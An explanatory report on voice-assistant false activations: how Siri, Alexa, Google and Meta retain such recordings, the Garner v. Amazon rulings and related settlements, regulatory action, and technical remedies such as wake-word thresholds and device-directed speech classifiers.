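The table shows how long the companies keep data from ordinary use. The rows for Siri and Alexa repeat policies described earlier.

| Service | What the company keeps | For how long | What the owner can change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Siri | Transcripts | Up to two years | Can opt in to sharing audio as well |
| Alexa | Recordings and transcripts | Until the owner deletes them | Can stop saving recordings, after which Amazon keeps transcripts for 30 days |
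| Gemini for Home | Voice requests and other activity | 18 months | Can choose 3 months, 36 months or no limit, or turn the history off |
| Gemini apps, with Keep Activity on | Conversations, including audio | 18 months, or up to three years for conversations that people have reviewed | Can choose a different limit, or turn Keep Activity off, which reduces it to 72 hours |

Google now has three sets of rules because it is replacing Google Assistant with Gemini. For the older Assistant, human reviewers, including outside contractors, read the text of requests after Google separates it from the user's account. *Your data stays private while Assistant's activation technologies improve* confirms that recordings from unintended activations stay on Google's servers if the user has chosen to save audio. Sounds that almost activate Assistant are not sent to Google. If the user has turned on a setting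 for improving Assistant, the phone may store these sounds and use them for federated learning, in which each device calculates adjustments to the model and shares those instead of the recordings.

On smart speakers with the newer assistant, the Home History setting controls what Google saves. According to Google's *Manage & delete your Gemini for Home activity*, the company uses this history to improve its services, including by training generative AI models. A separate setting controls whether Google uses audio recordings for that purpose.

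Google's *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice*, which covers Gemini on phones and computers, states that if Gemini activates by mistake and responds, Google treats what Gemini heard "like a normal activation". If Keep Activity is on, Google can use the transcript to reduce unintended activations for everyone. It uses the audio for this only if the user has also turned on a second setting, which is off by default.

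Under this rule, how Google handles the recording depends on Gemini's own response. If Gemini mistakes a remark at dinner for a request and answers, Google keeps the remark for 18 months, as it would a real question. The owner can find the remark in the log and delete it, but this does not delete conversations that reviewers have already seen, which Google keeps separately from the account for up to three years. Turning off Keep Activity prevents reviewers from using future conversations to improve Google's services, but Google may still have people look at them to protect its users and the public.

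The reforms of 2019 focused on audio. A transcript reveals less than a recording because it leaves out tone, background sounds and the speaker's voice. But it still contains the names, addresses and diagnoses that people mention, and VRT NWS used such details to find the people in its recordings. A transcript is also easier to search than a recording.

### The Ray-Ban Meta glasses in October 2026

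The most recent case involves Ray-Ban Meta smart glasses, which have microphones, a camera and an assistant called Meta AI. The wearer normally activates the assistant by saying "Hey Meta". On October 13, *Big surprise* (Keverenge, 2026), an article on the technology site Android Authority, reported complaints that the glasses were recording when the wearer had not said the phrase.

The main complaint came from an owner who posted in two Reddit groups. The owner said that audio recordings and transcripts of ordinary conversations had appeared in the Meta AI app, although nobody had said "Hey Meta" and the "Respond without Hey Meta" setting was off. According to the owner, this had happened with three pairs of glasses from the second and third generations, and had started after a recent software update. The owner also said that the glasses' internal notification light had sometimes come on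 during normal conversation. Several other owners replied that they had noticed similar activations. Android Authority did not reproduce the behaviour and found no evidence that it was widespread.

The owner had already contacted Meta support. According to TechSpot's *Meta's smart glasses were recording conversations without the wake phrase, company admits* (2026), support recommended deleting the voice history and turning off automatic updates, the microphone and camera permissions, and the sensor that detects when someone is wearing the glasses. The owner objected that these steps would disable the glasses' main functions without explaining the problem, and was consulting a lawyer about a possible class action.

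Keverenge asked Meta whether it knew of the reports, whether an update could be responsible, and what happened to audio from unintended activations. Meta replied in two sentences, saying "This issue has been resolved" and that people can review and delete the voice logs of their interactions with Meta AI at any time.

| Question | Owners' testimony | Meta's statement |
|---|---|---|
| Did the glasses record without "Hey Meta"? | Yes, on three pairs belonging to one owner, with similar reports from several others | There was an "issue", which Meta did not describe |
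| What caused it? | It began after a software update | No answer |
| How many people did it affect? | Unknown | No answer |
| What happened to the audio? | Recordings and transcripts were in the app | Users can delete their voice logs |
| Is it over? | Unknown | Yes |

TechSpot therefore went further than Meta did when it reported in its headline that the company had admitted to the recordings. Still, Meta would probably not have called the issue resolved if it believed the owners were mistaken. It is reasonable to conclude that at least some glasses had an activation problem and that Meta changed something to correct it.

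The cause is harder to establish. A broken microphone is unlikely to explain a fault in three pairs, but one person owned them all, so they may have been used with the same phone, account and voice. If the recordings began with phrases resembling "Hey Meta", the update may have made the detector too sensitive, and these were false activations in the strict sense. If they began with no such phrase, the software may have ignored the owner's setting and treated ordinary talk as a continuation of an earlier request. The owners had the recordings and could have compared the opening words, but neither article describes them.

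Glasses also change who is likely to be recorded. A smart speaker mostly picks up a household and its guests, but glasses go wherever the wearer goes, and the person the wearer is talking to is usually a bystander. The light that came on was inside the frame, where the wearer could see it but someone facing them probably could not.

People were still reviewing recordings in 2026, including video from Meta's glasses. In March, contractors in Nairobi said they had watched hours of footage from the glasses, some of it showing people undressing, using the bathroom or having sex. TechSpot reports that this footage came through a feature called "live AI", so it is not evidence of false activations. Meta has not said whether anyone listened to the conversations owners found in their logs in October.

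## What have courts and regulators decided about accidental recordings?

In the United States, a company that warns of false activations has a strong defence against customers who accepted its terms, but a much weaker one against other people in the home who did not. The fullest ruling is in Garner v. Amazon, a federal case in Seattle that is still partly open. Google and Apple settled similar suits before any court decided whether they had broken the law.

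### What Amazon told its customers

Kaeli Garner and others sued Amazon in 2021, alleging that its devices recorded conversations without a wake word, stored the recordings permanently and passed some to human reviewers. Some of the plaintiffs had registered an Alexa device themselves and others lived with someone who had, and this difference decided much of the case.

Washington State's wiretap law forbids recording a private conversation without the consent of everyone in it. According to the U.S. District Court for the Western District of Washington's *Order Granting in Part Defendants' Motion to Dismiss* (2022), people count as consenting if someone has effectively announced the recording, or if they know it will happen. Customers setting up a device had to tap "Continue" below a notice that Amazon keeps audio in the cloud. Amazon also disclosed that Alexa would sometimes record by accident,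 and compared this to a person in the street turning their head at what sounds like their name. (A passer-by, of course, doesn't send a company a copy of what they overhear.)

The plaintiffs replied that Amazon needed consent for each recording, and that it had never announced it would record private conversations without a wake word. Law Street Media's *Consumers Score Partial Victory Against Amazon in 'Alexa' Voice Recording Privacy Suit* reports that Judge Robert Lasnik found the registered users had consented, which ended their state and federal wiretap claims. The unregistered users had never agreed to Amazon's terms, so their claims continued.

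Registered users could still argue that Amazon had deceived them as consumers. In July 2025, Lasnik let them pursue this claim as a class, so a few plaintiffs could sue on behalf of all registered users. He refused the unregistered users a class for their wiretap claims. MLex's *Alexa users get one class certified in US privacy suit against Amazon* (2025) explains that the unregistered users had offered no way to work out how many unauthorised recordings Amazon had made of each person. Amazon has no list of these users, who include its customers' spouses, children and guests.

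Amazon asked the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, to review the class. According to Bloomberg Law's *Amazon Asks Ninth Circuit to Review Alexa Privacy Damages Class* (2025), it objected that the class might include people without standing to sue, and that Lasnik had not properly examined how the plaintiffs would prove damages. The plaintiffs opposed an immediate appeal because the case was already in its late stages. The case went ahead in Seattle, where the class lost its claim eight months later.

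### Why the consumer-protection claim failed

On March 31, 2026, Lasnik granted Amazon summary judgment on the consumer claim. A judge can grant summary judgment, which decides a claim without a trial, when no reasonable jury could find for the other side on the evidence. The plaintiffs had to show that Amazon did something unfair or deceptive and that this caused them a loss. Conduct could count as deceptive if it could mislead a substantial part of the public, even if Amazon did not mean to deceive anyone.

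According to the *Order Granting in Part Defendants' Motion for Summary Judgment*, the plaintiffs' first complaint was that Amazon had hidden the existence and frequency of false activations. Judge Lasnik held that Amazon had disclosed their existence during registration, and that their actual frequency did not make anything Amazon had told customers misleading. He considered it accurate to say that Alexa wakes when it detects a sound pattern matching the wake word. He also thought customers could infer that the rate would vary, since a household with a Lexus or a relative named Alexa might have false activations every day.

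The plaintiffs also objected that each recording begins a fraction of a second before the wake word. Amazon's published FAQ had mentioned "a few seconds of audio before the wake word" since 2014, which is more than the company actually recorded.

Lasnik relied on an earlier case, Gray v. Amazon, in which customers objected to Amazon's use of Alexa voice data to target advertising. MediaPost's *Amazon Prevails In Privacy Battle Over Alexa Ad Targeting* reports that the Ninth Circuit sided with Amazon because it had disclosed the practice in its privacy notice. The customers asked for a new hearing, arguing that Amazon had not stated in any of its documents that it might use voice recordings to target ads. They also warned that the decision would reward companies for being vague, according to MediaPost's *Court Turns Away Amazon Users In Battle Over Ad Targeting*. The court denied their request.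 Their objection is weaker in Garner, at least on the existence of false activations, because Amazon had described those specifically.

The claim about retention was stronger. Since at least 2019, Amazon had told customers in its published answers that they could find audio from false activations in their voice history, and that people reviewed a very small sample of requests. For the earlier years, Lasnik assumed that Amazon's disclosures about keeping, reviewing and using this audio had been misleading. He also assumed that Amazon had failed to delete some recordings on request, and that its promise to delete them was misleading because it kept the transcripts. He assumed all this for the sake of argument and made no finding that Amazon had done wrong.

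The claim still failed, because the plaintiffs could not connect these practices to a loss of their own. None of them said they had tried to delete a recording. Amazon also produced undisputed evidence that no person had reviewed the false activations from the plaintiffs' accounts. That evidence covers only those accounts, so it does not contradict the workers who said in 2019 that they had heard accidental recordings of other customers.

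The plaintiffs' remaining argument was that Amazon had taken valuable voice data without paying for it. Lasnik assumed that this could count as a loss. But the plaintiffs offered no evidence that they had read the disclosures they called misleading, so Amazon's wording could not have caused the loss.

Amazon's published warnings counted in its favour even if a customer had never opened them, because the test for deception is whether a reasonable consumer would be misled. But customers who had not read the warnings could not show that anything missing from them had caused a loss. Each rule makes sense separately, but together they make it hard for the many people who tap "Continue" without reading to win a claim.

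The plaintiffs asked Lasnik to reinstate the claim. They argued in April 2026 that he had ignored competing evidence about how clearly Amazon disclosed accidental activations, according to Law360's *Garner et al v. Amazon.com Inc et al*. Amazon opposed the request in May.

### Amazon's own figures

The lawsuit also brought out figures from inside Amazon. The evidence suggested hundreds of millions of false activations since Alexa's introduction, or one to three per device per month. The order also says that a device decides about 2.4 million times a month whether it has heard the wake word, and is wrong about once in a million decisions. The two figures agree, since

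2,400,000 × 1/1,000,000 = 2.4 false activations a month.

Amazon called false activations "exceedingly rare" internally but declined to describe them publicly as "very rare", because most people would eventually experience one. This helped it in court, because the plaintiffs could have compared the public description with the actual numbers if Amazon had published it.

Amazon's rate is much lower than the laboratory tests suggest. The earlier estimate was that in a home with one Echo Dot, the light would come on by mistake about 4 to 9 times a week, or 19 to 38 times a month. That estimate was based on four hours of speech a day, while Amazon's average presumably includes speakers in quiet bedrooms and homes with little television. Amazon can also count only the mistakes it recognises, and its counting method is not given in the order. If both the device and the server wrongly classify a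 recording as a request, it may not be included in the total.

The order gives a third figure, about 1 false activation in every 100 recordings. The owners studied by Malkin and colleagues classified more than 10% of their recordings as unintentional, but that share included speech not meant for the assistant even if someone had said the wake word. Those owners typically had 30 recordings a week, so a 1% rate would mean 1.3 false activations a month, which is within Amazon's range.

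### People who had not accepted the terms

By March 2026, only four people's wiretap claims were still undecided. Lasnik had already found that two others, Garner and Ronald Johnson, had agreed to Amazon's terms by registering a device themselves. The table includes all six people because the order also formally dismissed Garner's and Johnson's claims. Each person's result depended mainly on who had registered the device.

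| Plaintiff | State | Who registered a device | Wiretap claims after the order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kaeli Garner | California | Garner | Dismissed |
| Ronald Johnson | Pennsylvania | Johnson | Dismissed |
| Michael McNealy | New Hampshire | His wife, acting for both of them | Dismissed |
| Lorlie Tesoriero | Washington | Her husband | State claim continues for false activations before the lawsuit, federal claim for false activations |
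| Ricky Babani | Florida | Another member of his household | State claim continues, and federal claim for false activations |
| Caron Watkins | Maryland | Another member of her household | State claim continues, and federal claim for false activations |

Amazon wrote its terms to cover everyone who uses Alexa under the owner's account. Judge Lasnik held that the terms could not bind Tesoriero, Babani or Watkins. Their claims relied on wiretap laws that apply with or without a contract, and using an appliance somebody else bought does not mean accepting the terms of its purchase.

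One person can accept terms for another who has authorised it, but under Washington law marriage alone does not establish that authority. The McNealys bought their first Alexa device together, and Mr McNealy let his wife do anything she wanted on his behalf with electronic equipment, so he was bound by the terms she accepted. Tesoriero had said only that she wasn't technically minded and left such things to her husband. She might have meant that he could agree to contracts for her, or only that he unpacked and assembled the device.

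Amazon then argued that Tesoriero had consented by living with Alexa and using it. It relied on State v. Townsend, a 2002 case in which Washington's Supreme Court held that a man who sent emails and chat messages had consented to having them recorded. An email, like a message on an answering machine, is useful only if something records it. Lasnik accepted the comparison for commands that people give to Alexa, but rejected it for false activations. A couple talking in their kitchen are not using any technology to communicate, so their conversation doesn't imply consent to a recording.

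Tesoriero had created a voice profile to help Alexa understand her accent, and she knew that Alexa responded to its wake word. Lasnik found that this did not prove she knew it might record other conversations. By the time she sued in 2021, she plainly knew about false activations. She kept living with the device and using it, so Lasnik held that she had impliedly consented to recordings made after she sued.

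Under this rule, a person who learns about false activations may lose the right to complain about future ones unless they leave or get the device removed, which may not be their decision. The rule also encourages companies to make sure everyone in a home has heard about the problem, even if the problem gets no better.

Amazon also argued under Washington law that Alexa is not designed to record conversations meant for other people. Lasnik replied that it is designed to record speech, and that the law still covers it when it does so by accident. Amazon then argued that accidental recordings are too short or garbled to count as conversations. Lasnik thought this might be true of some, but a court would have to examine them one by one. The recordings that Amazon's servers mistake for requests are the longest, so they are the most likely to count as conversations.

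### Can an owner consent for a guest?

Washington requires everyone in a private conversation to consent to being recorded, so an owner's agreement with Amazon does not cover a dinner guest. The guest might still consent by knowing about the recording and continuing to talk. Lasnik's reasoning about Tesoriero after 2021 suggests this, but she lived with the device, and he did not have to decide what a guest should do.

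Federal wiretap law is more permissive. It generally allows an interception if one party to the conversation consented beforehand or if the interceptor is a party. Lasnik had already ruled that Amazon is a party to commands that people intentionally give to Alexa, but in his 2022 ruling he wrote that, in false activations, one could reasonably see Amazon as "an interloper rather than a party".

Read literally, the federal exception might allow an owner's consent to cover a conversation between the owner and a guest, but it would not cover two guests talking while the owner is out of the room. Amazon did not make this argument against the federal claims, so Lasnik did not rule on it in the 2026 order. A court considering it would also have to decide whether accepting a general warning at registration counts as consent to a particular recording years later.

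### The Google and Apple settlements

The case against Google began in July 2019, the month journalists revealed that contractors were listening to Assistant recordings. The plaintiffs alleged that devices recorded people who had not said "Hey Google" or pressed a button, and that Google passed recordings to contractors without permission. They also alleged that some devices could activate at the sound of breaking glass or a smoke alarm. Insurance Journal's *Google Settles Google Assistant Privacy Lawsuit for $68 Million* (2026) adds that users complained of getting ads after false activations. Google denied wrongdoing.

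In 2022, Judge Beth Labson Freeman allowed buyers of Google's devices to sue as a class for breach of contract and unfair competition. She refused to certify a class of users the Assistant had recorded through false activations, and a class of users whose recordings had reached a human reviewer. In both the Google and Amazon cases, it was easier to form a class of customers than one based on the recordings.

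According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Notice of Proposed Class Action Settlement*, the settlement covers US buyers of Google's own devices between May 2016 and March 2026. It also covers users and members of their households if a false activation recorded them or Google disclosed their communications to an outside reviewer. Visitors are not covered unless they are users themselves or live with one.

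Buyers receive four points for each device, up to three devices, while people who claim they were recorded receive one point. The fund is divided in proportion to points, so buying one speaker brings four times as much money as having a private conversation recorded. This probably reflects the strength of the two groups' legal positions more than the harm they suffered.

*Google Assistant $68 Million Privacy Settlement Gets First Nod* (Bloomberg Tax, 2026) reports that Freeman gave preliminary approval in March 2026. She held the final hearing on October 1 and approved the settlement on October 13. *Google's $68m Assistant privacy settlement wins final court approval* (Rijo, 2026) reports about 1.49 million claims and expected payments of roughly $18 to $56 for buyers and $2 to $10 for people in the privacy group. The lawyers receive $22.7 million in fees and about $1 million for costs, which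 leaves less than $30 per claim on average before administrative costs. Freeman overruled all seven objections. Google could not start paying until the court had entered a final judgment.

Apple agreed in December 2024 to pay $95 million to settle a similar case, Lopez v. Apple, while also denying wrongdoing. The settlement covered US owners of Siri devices who said Siri had activated unintentionally during a private conversation between September 2014 and the end of 2024. They could claim up to $20 per device for up to five devices.

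Neither settlement establishes whether false activations are illegal. A company may settle because it expects to lose, or because a trial would cost more and make internal documents public. The amounts are also a poor guide to how seriously a court would have taken the recordings.

### The lawsuit over Meta's glasses

The reports about Meta's glasses quickly led to a lawsuit, Subia v. Meta, filed in a federal court in California on October 19, 2026. A user alleges that his glasses recorded several of his conversations although he had not said the trigger words. Law360's *Meta Glasses Record Convos Without Being Asked, Suit Says* describes the case as a proposed class action. No court has ruled on the allegations.

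Garner suggests that much will depend on what Meta told the user when he set up the glasses. A warning that similar phrases can activate them might cover a detector's mistake. The warning would help Meta less if the software ignored a setting that required "Hey Meta", because it would then have recorded the user in a way he had specifically declined. The people he was talking to may have a stronger claim than he does, since they accepted no terms and may not have known that the glasses could record. One of California's privacy laws also requires everyone in a confidential conversation to consent to being recorded.

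### Regulators in the United States and Europe

A regulator can bring a case without finding a customer who read the privacy notice and lost money because of it. In 2023, Amazon agreed to pay $25 million to settle allegations by the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) that it had kept children's Alexa recordings indefinitely and failed to delete data fully when parents asked. The plaintiffs in Garner also complained about failure to delete, but that claim was unsuccessful because none of them had asked Amazon to delete anything. The FTC's *Amazon Proposed Stipulated Order* covers Alexa and any comparable service that replaces it. The FTC case concerned what happened to recordings after they were made, and did not decide whether a false activation is itself unlawful.

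Under European data protection law, a company needs a legal basis for handling anyone's personal data, whether or not that person is its customer. If the basis is consent, the person concerned has to give it, and a device's owner normally cannot give it for another adult. In 2021, the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national regulators, issued guidelines on voice assistants. They generally require consent to store or access information on a device for any purpose other than carrying out the user's request. A false activation involves no request, so that exception seems unlikely to cover it.

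German and French authorities have both acted in response to people listening to voice assistant recordings. In August 2019, Hamburg's data protection commissioner opened proceedings to stop Google from having people evaluate Assistant recordings, and Google agreed to pause the practice in the European Union for at least three months. Google's main European regulator is in Ireland, so Hamburg could use only an urgent procedure whose measures last up to three months. In France, the Ligue des droits de l'Homme, a human rights group, filed a complaint about Siri recordings in 2025, based on testimony from a former Apple contractor. The Paris prosecutor's office confirmed that October that it had opened an investigation, which does not mean that Apple broke the law.

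### What the rulings ask of a designer

Garner sets a fairly low standard for what a company should tell its own customers. The company should explain before or during setup that false activations happen and what causes them, and its published answers should describe how it keeps and uses the audio. It doesn't have to say how often false activations happen, and giving a vague reassurance may be riskier than saying nothing. Companies therefore have little reason to publish the figures that buyers would need to compare products.

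Keeping a recording after recognising it as a mistake carries more legal risk. The plaintiffs alleged that Amazon stored and used audio after confirming that nobody had meant it for Alexa, and Lasnik was willing to assume that Amazon's disclosures about this had once been misleading. A company that deletes such audio immediately has less to justify and less audio that could leak. But deletion does not necessarily prevent a wiretap claim, because the recording has already happened.

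Processing speech on the device might not prevent one either. The plaintiffs distinguished between recording a command locally and streaming it to Amazon, but Lasnik said the issue was consent to the recording itself, wherever it was made. He was discussing intentional commands, and did not consider whether the short buffer that a speaker constantly overwrites is also a recording. If it were, a device could record a private conversation without activating.

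Bystanders are the hardest group to design for, because a notice in the owner's app does not reach them. Lasnik looked for evidence of what Tesoriero herself knew, and a policy published online was not enough. A company could try to inform everyone in a household, but it cannot easily inform every visitor or everyone who talks to someone wearing smart glasses.

Lasnik also left for trial the question of whether a predictable accident can be intentional, since federal law forbids only intentional interception. Nobody at Amazon chose to record any particular conversation between Tesoriero and her husband, but the company sold the devices knowing that roughly 1 recording in 100 would be a false activation, and it set the threshold that helps determine that rate. If a jury decides that knowing the rate is enough to show intent, a manufacturer's choice of threshold could become evidence in such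 cases.

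## What reduces false activations, and at what cost?

Most remedies either make the assistant miss more genuine requests or require effort from its owner. A few leave the number of false activations unchanged and only reduce how much audio the device sends. Researchers have not measured the effect of every remedy they have proposed. Much recent work concerns software that estimates whether a person is talking to the assistant. This software can catch a wake-word detector's mistakes, but companies also use it to let people leave out the wake word. The evidence so far suggests that errors become more frequent and harder to notice when people do so.

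### Stricter thresholds

Raising the threshold is the simplest remedy, and some manufacturers let owners do it. In April 2020, Google added a setting for how readily its assistant responds to the wake word. Schönherr and colleagues left it at the default in their tests, and Dubois and colleagues recommended that manufacturers offer different sensitivity levels. Neither team measured how much such a setting helps.

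Google's 2017 measurements on its phone detectors give a rough idea of the exchange. Between the most lenient and the strictest setting, false activations fell from 0.02 to 0.006 per hour of television, and missed wake words rose from 3.5% to 5.6%. In a home with four hours of speech and ten requests a day, the stricter setting would mean

(0.02 − 0.006) × 4 = 0.056 fewer false activations a day, and

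10 × 2.1% = 0.21 more missed requests a day.

The owner would avoid one false activation every 18 days but have to repeat one more request every five days. Someone who makes only one request a day would avoid the same number of false activations but have to repeat one more request only every seven weeks. No single factory setting suits both homes, which is a good argument for letting owners choose.

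The owner's choice also affects other people. A missed request delays the owner by a few seconds, but a false activation can send a guest's conversation to a company, and the guest has no say in the setting.

### Choosing a wake word

A longer wake word gives the detector more sounds to check. Schönherr and colleagues recommend using two words, because adding "Hey" takes the user almost no effort. In their test with dictionary words, 45 triggers resembled "Cortana" and 38 resembled "Hey Cortana". But "Echo", the shortest wake word in the test, had only 23. The team concluded that false activations depend on how much a wake word differs from common words, and that adding a word is one way to increase the difference.

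The comparison between "Cortana" and "Hey Cortana" is weak evidence about whether longer wake phrases reduce false activations. Microsoft's speaker accepted both, so the researchers could only sort its false activations by which phrase the triggering words resembled. A speaker that required "Hey" might have had far fewer.

*Adaptive Knowledge Distillation for Device-Directed Speech Detection*, by Chi, Pesce and colleagues at Apple (2025), provides a more direct comparison. The researchers trained one small model to recognise requests beginning with "Hey Agent" or just "Agent", presumably stand-ins for "Hey Siri" and "Siri". Its equal error rate, the value at which the false and missed activation rates are equal, was 1.05% with "Hey" and 4.19% without it.

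That fourfold difference may be based on only a few errors. Nearly all the paper's results for the two phrases are multiples of about 0.52%, which suggests the rates were calculated from only about 190 recordings of one kind. If so, 1.05% means two errors and 4.19% means eight. The larger model that the researchers used for training also did better with "Hey", at 1.66% against 3.87%, so the direction of the effect is probably right.

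Companies consider more than error rates when they pick a wake word. According to Schönherr and colleagues, Amazon was inspired by the computer in *Star Trek*, wanted a word that people rarely say, and liked the soft vowels and the "x" in "Alexa". One of Siri's founders named it after a co-worker in Norway. Apple later chose "Hey Siri" because it sounded natural, and has since allowed "Siri" alone, which is a syllable shorter but makes false activations more likely.

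Echo owners can change the wake word for free, but the two main studies ranked Amazon's words differently, so it's unclear which one to pick. Owners can at least avoid words that people in the home often say, such as a relative's name. Dubois and colleagues suggest letting owners choose any word they like. Snowboy, an open-source detector, allowed this in 2020, but it didn't run on ordinary smart speakers.

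### Checking again in the cloud

Amazon introduced cloud verification in May 2017, and by 2020 Apple, Google and Microsoft used it too. In tests by Schönherr and colleagues, the server also accepted about half of all false activations, but only 8 of Cortana's 197. These figures are approximate because the server sometimes accepted a sound on one play and rejected it on another.

The detector on the Invoke, Cortana's speaker, made about twice as many mistakes as the Echo Dot set to "Alexa". But after the server's check, the Invoke had 8 false activations left, while the Echo Dot had roughly 50. The Invoke was therefore the worst speaker for keeping private audio in the house, but one of the better ones for avoiding long recordings and unwanted answers.

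The server's check happens after the device has started sending audio, so it shortens uploads but doesn't prevent them. Suppose a smart speaker has 100 false activations, and sends 1.5 seconds of audio for each one the server rejects and 10 seconds for each one it accepts. The table compares the total audio sent with the total if an equally accurate check ran on the device before any upload.

| Check | Share rejected | Uploads | Audio sent |
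|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 100 | 1,000 seconds |
| In the cloud | 50% | 100 | 575 seconds |
| On the device | 50% | 50 | 500 seconds |
| In the cloud, at Cortana's rate | 96% | 100 | 184 seconds |
| On the device, at Cortana's rate | 96% | 4 | 40 seconds |

If a check catches only half of false activations, moving it onto the device halves the number of uploads but only slightly reduces the amount of audio uploaded, because most of that audio comes from the false activations the check misses. For someone worried about long recordings, the check's accuracy therefore matters more than where it runs.

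### Checking again on the device

The companies' servers can already recognise many false activations, so Dubois and colleagues urge manufacturers to run that check on the speaker itself. Apple has done this on its recent devices. The obstacle is computing power, since wake-word detection alone used about half of the first-generation Echo's processor time.

Schönherr and colleagues propose a compromise for devices that can transcribe speech but can't run the largest models. After detecting the wake word, the speaker would transcribe what follows. If it found a question or command, it would upload only the short clip containing the supposed wake word. It would send the request itself, as text or audio, only if the server confirmed the wake word. A false activation could then reveal a second of sound but not the rest of the conversation, unless the conversation resembled a command. The speaker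 would need more computing power and would probably answer more slowly.

### Blocking known recordings

The Echo uses acoustic fingerprints to ignore television commercials that contain the wake word. The device held 50 fingerprints, about 40 of which changed each week, and Amazon's servers held a larger collection. Nobody can fingerprint a live broadcast in advance, so Amazon looks for a sudden peak of activations with the same fingerprint in many homes and then tells the devices to stop.

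No published test shows how many activations fingerprinting prevents. Schönherr and colleagues found that the Echo recognised some commercials correctly but also matched others that were not in its database. Fingerprints can't help with household conversation, because nobody has recorded it beforehand and it doesn't occur in thousands of homes at once. Fingerprinting also reduces privacy, because the Echo reported its matches to Amazon.

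### Buttons and gaze

Sound can't trigger a button, although people sometimes press one by accident. Android Central's *Ray-Ban Meta tips and tricks* recommends that owners of Meta's smart glasses save battery by turning off "Hey Meta" and holding the touchpad on the frame instead. The wearer gives up hands-free use, but reaching for the glasses is easier than crossing a room to a speaker.

Using gaze to activate a speaker keeps the user's hands free. Schönherr and colleagues describe a 2020 study in which Mhaidli and co-authors added a depth camera to a smart speaker so that it activated only when the user faced it or raised their voice. This reduced the risk of accidental activation, but the user had to be in the camera's line of sight, and participants were uneasy about having a camera in the room.

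In *Selective Attention System (SAS)*, Attention Labs, which sells software for recognising when people are speaking to a device, tested how much a camera improves its system. The test used 60 hours of recordings from homes and offices. With sound alone, the system accepted 83% of the speech meant for the device, and 89% of the speech it accepted was meant for the device. Adding gaze direction and posture from the camera raised these figures to 93% and 97%. The camera helped least when one person spoke in a quiet room and most with four people and loud background noise. These are a vendor's results on its own recordings, but the pattern is plausible because people in a group usually look at the person they are talking to.

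### Mute switches and recording logs

Most smart speakers have a switch that turns off the microphone, which prevents all false activations but also blocks hands-free requests. In a 2018 study by Lau and co-authors, most participants said they would rather unplug the speaker than mute it. Some didn't trust the switch, and others saw no point in a voice assistant that couldn't hear them.

Reviewing the log lets owners delete what the device has recorded, but it doesn't prevent false activations. In a 2019 study of 116 owners, Malkin's team found that almost half did not know the company stored their recordings, and only a few had ever deleted one. Logs can also harm other members of a household. Two participants in Lau's study used theirs to monitor people who had spoken to the speaker.

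These studies had small samples and predate Amazon's and Google's changes to their settings. No more recent figures show how often owners use either control. Still, Dubois and colleagues are probably right to object that such remedies put the burden on the customer, who has to foresee a private conversation to mute the speaker and suspect a recording to look for it.

Schönherr and colleagues suggest two ways to reduce the effort, though they didn't build or test either. An owner could say "Alexa, please start ignoring me" and later wake the speaker by repeating its name three times, a sequence that rarely occurs by accident. The company could also put likely mistakes, such as recordings that contain no question, at the top of the log.

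### Classifiers for device-directed speech

A wake-word detector scores about a second of sound. A classifier for device-directed speech scores a whole utterance, and sometimes what came before it, to estimate whether the speaker was addressing the assistant.

Wording often helps a voice assistant tell whether someone is speaking to it. "Set a timer for ten minutes" sounds like a command, while "I told her that last week" does not. People may also change their tone. *Selective Attention System (SAS)* summarises research showing that people speak to devices more loudly and slowly than to each other, with a wider range of pitch. Siegert, by contrast, assumed that people address machines in a flatter voice. A classifier that relies on tone may therefore work for some users and not for others.

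Neither may be enough for short utterances. "Turn that on" can sound the same whether the speaker is addressing the assistant or someone standing next to the television. Attention Labs' system therefore also uses the previous eight seconds of the interaction. If someone has just spoken to the device, it treats an ambiguous remark as more likely to be a request. Without this history, its F1 score, which combines the two percentages given above for accepted speech, fell from 0.95 to 0.57. The company deliberately included many ambiguous remarks in the test, so the history would probably matter less in ordinary use.

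Amazon developed an early version in 2018 so that customers could make follow-up requests without repeating "Alexa". It combined the sound of the utterance, the transcript and measures of the speech recogniser's confidence, and had an equal error rate of 5.2%.

Apple's researchers later turned to large language models, which are better at judging whether a sentence makes sense as a request. *A Multimodal Approach to Device-Directed Speech Detection with Large Language Models* (2024) gave such a model information from the sound as well as the words. Rudovic, Dighe and colleagues added the user's previous request in *Device-Directed Speech Detection for Follow-up Conversations Using Large Language Models* (2024). "What about tomorrow?" is easier to classify when it follows a question about the weather. With the threshold set to reject 10% of genuine follow-ups, using the previous request together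 with information about the recogniser's uncertainty reduced false alarms by 20% to 40%.

*SELMA* (Wagner, Churchill and colleagues, 2025) used one model with about 8 billion parameters for several of an assistant's tasks. The model received a recording and a written question, such as whether the recording contained the trigger phrase or whether the speaker was addressing a virtual assistant. It wrote a transcript and then answered yes or no, and the researchers used the probability of "yes" as the score. In deciding whether speech was meant for the assistant, SELMA had an equal error rate of 7.78%, compared with 10.00% for an older Apple system built on the language model GPT-2.

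A model of that size is far too large for a smart speaker. Chi and colleagues used a model with about 5 million parameters, trained on 2,700 hours of audio. They also trained it to imitate a speech-recognition model with 79 million parameters, a technique called knowledge distillation. On follow-up requests, this reduced the small model's equal error rate from 10.87% to 8.70%, compared with 7.74% for the 79-million-parameter model. Distillation closed about two-thirds of the gap between the two models without requiring more computation on the device.

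Both Apple papers tested one model on speech with and without a wake word:

| Study | Task | Equal error rate |
|---|---|---|
| Wagner and colleagues | Detecting the trigger phrase | 0.12% |
| Wagner and colleagues | Deciding whether speech is meant for the assistant | 7.78% |
| Chi and colleagues | Recognising requests with "Hey Agent" | 1.05% |
| Chi and colleagues | Recognising requests with "Agent" | 4.19% |
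| Chi and colleagues | Recognising follow-up requests with no wake word | 8.70% |

Each task had its own test recordings, so the ratios are not exact. SELMA also had about 7 million training clips for the trigger phrase and only 237,000 recordings for the harder task. But differences in the data alone can't explain a 65-fold difference. Deciding whether someone said a particular phrase is much easier than deciding whom they were talking to.

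Amazon's 5.2% from 2018 and Apple's later results came from different recordings, so Amazon's better figure doesn't show that classifiers have become worse. The companies rarely release their test sets, which makes it hard to compare their systems or measure progress across the field.

### A second check or a replacement

Wagner and colleagues say these classifiers can be used to catch speech that a wake-word detector has accepted by mistake, and to recognise requests that have no wake word.

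Adding the classifier as a second check cannot increase false activations, because the assistant responds only if both the detector and the classifier accept the sound. However, the classifier also rejects some genuine requests. At an error rate of 8% in both directions, it would stop 92% of false activations, but an owner who makes ten requests a day would lose almost six a week. A manufacturer would probably choose a more lenient threshold and stop fewer false activations, closer to the 55% in the test by Saraswat's team.

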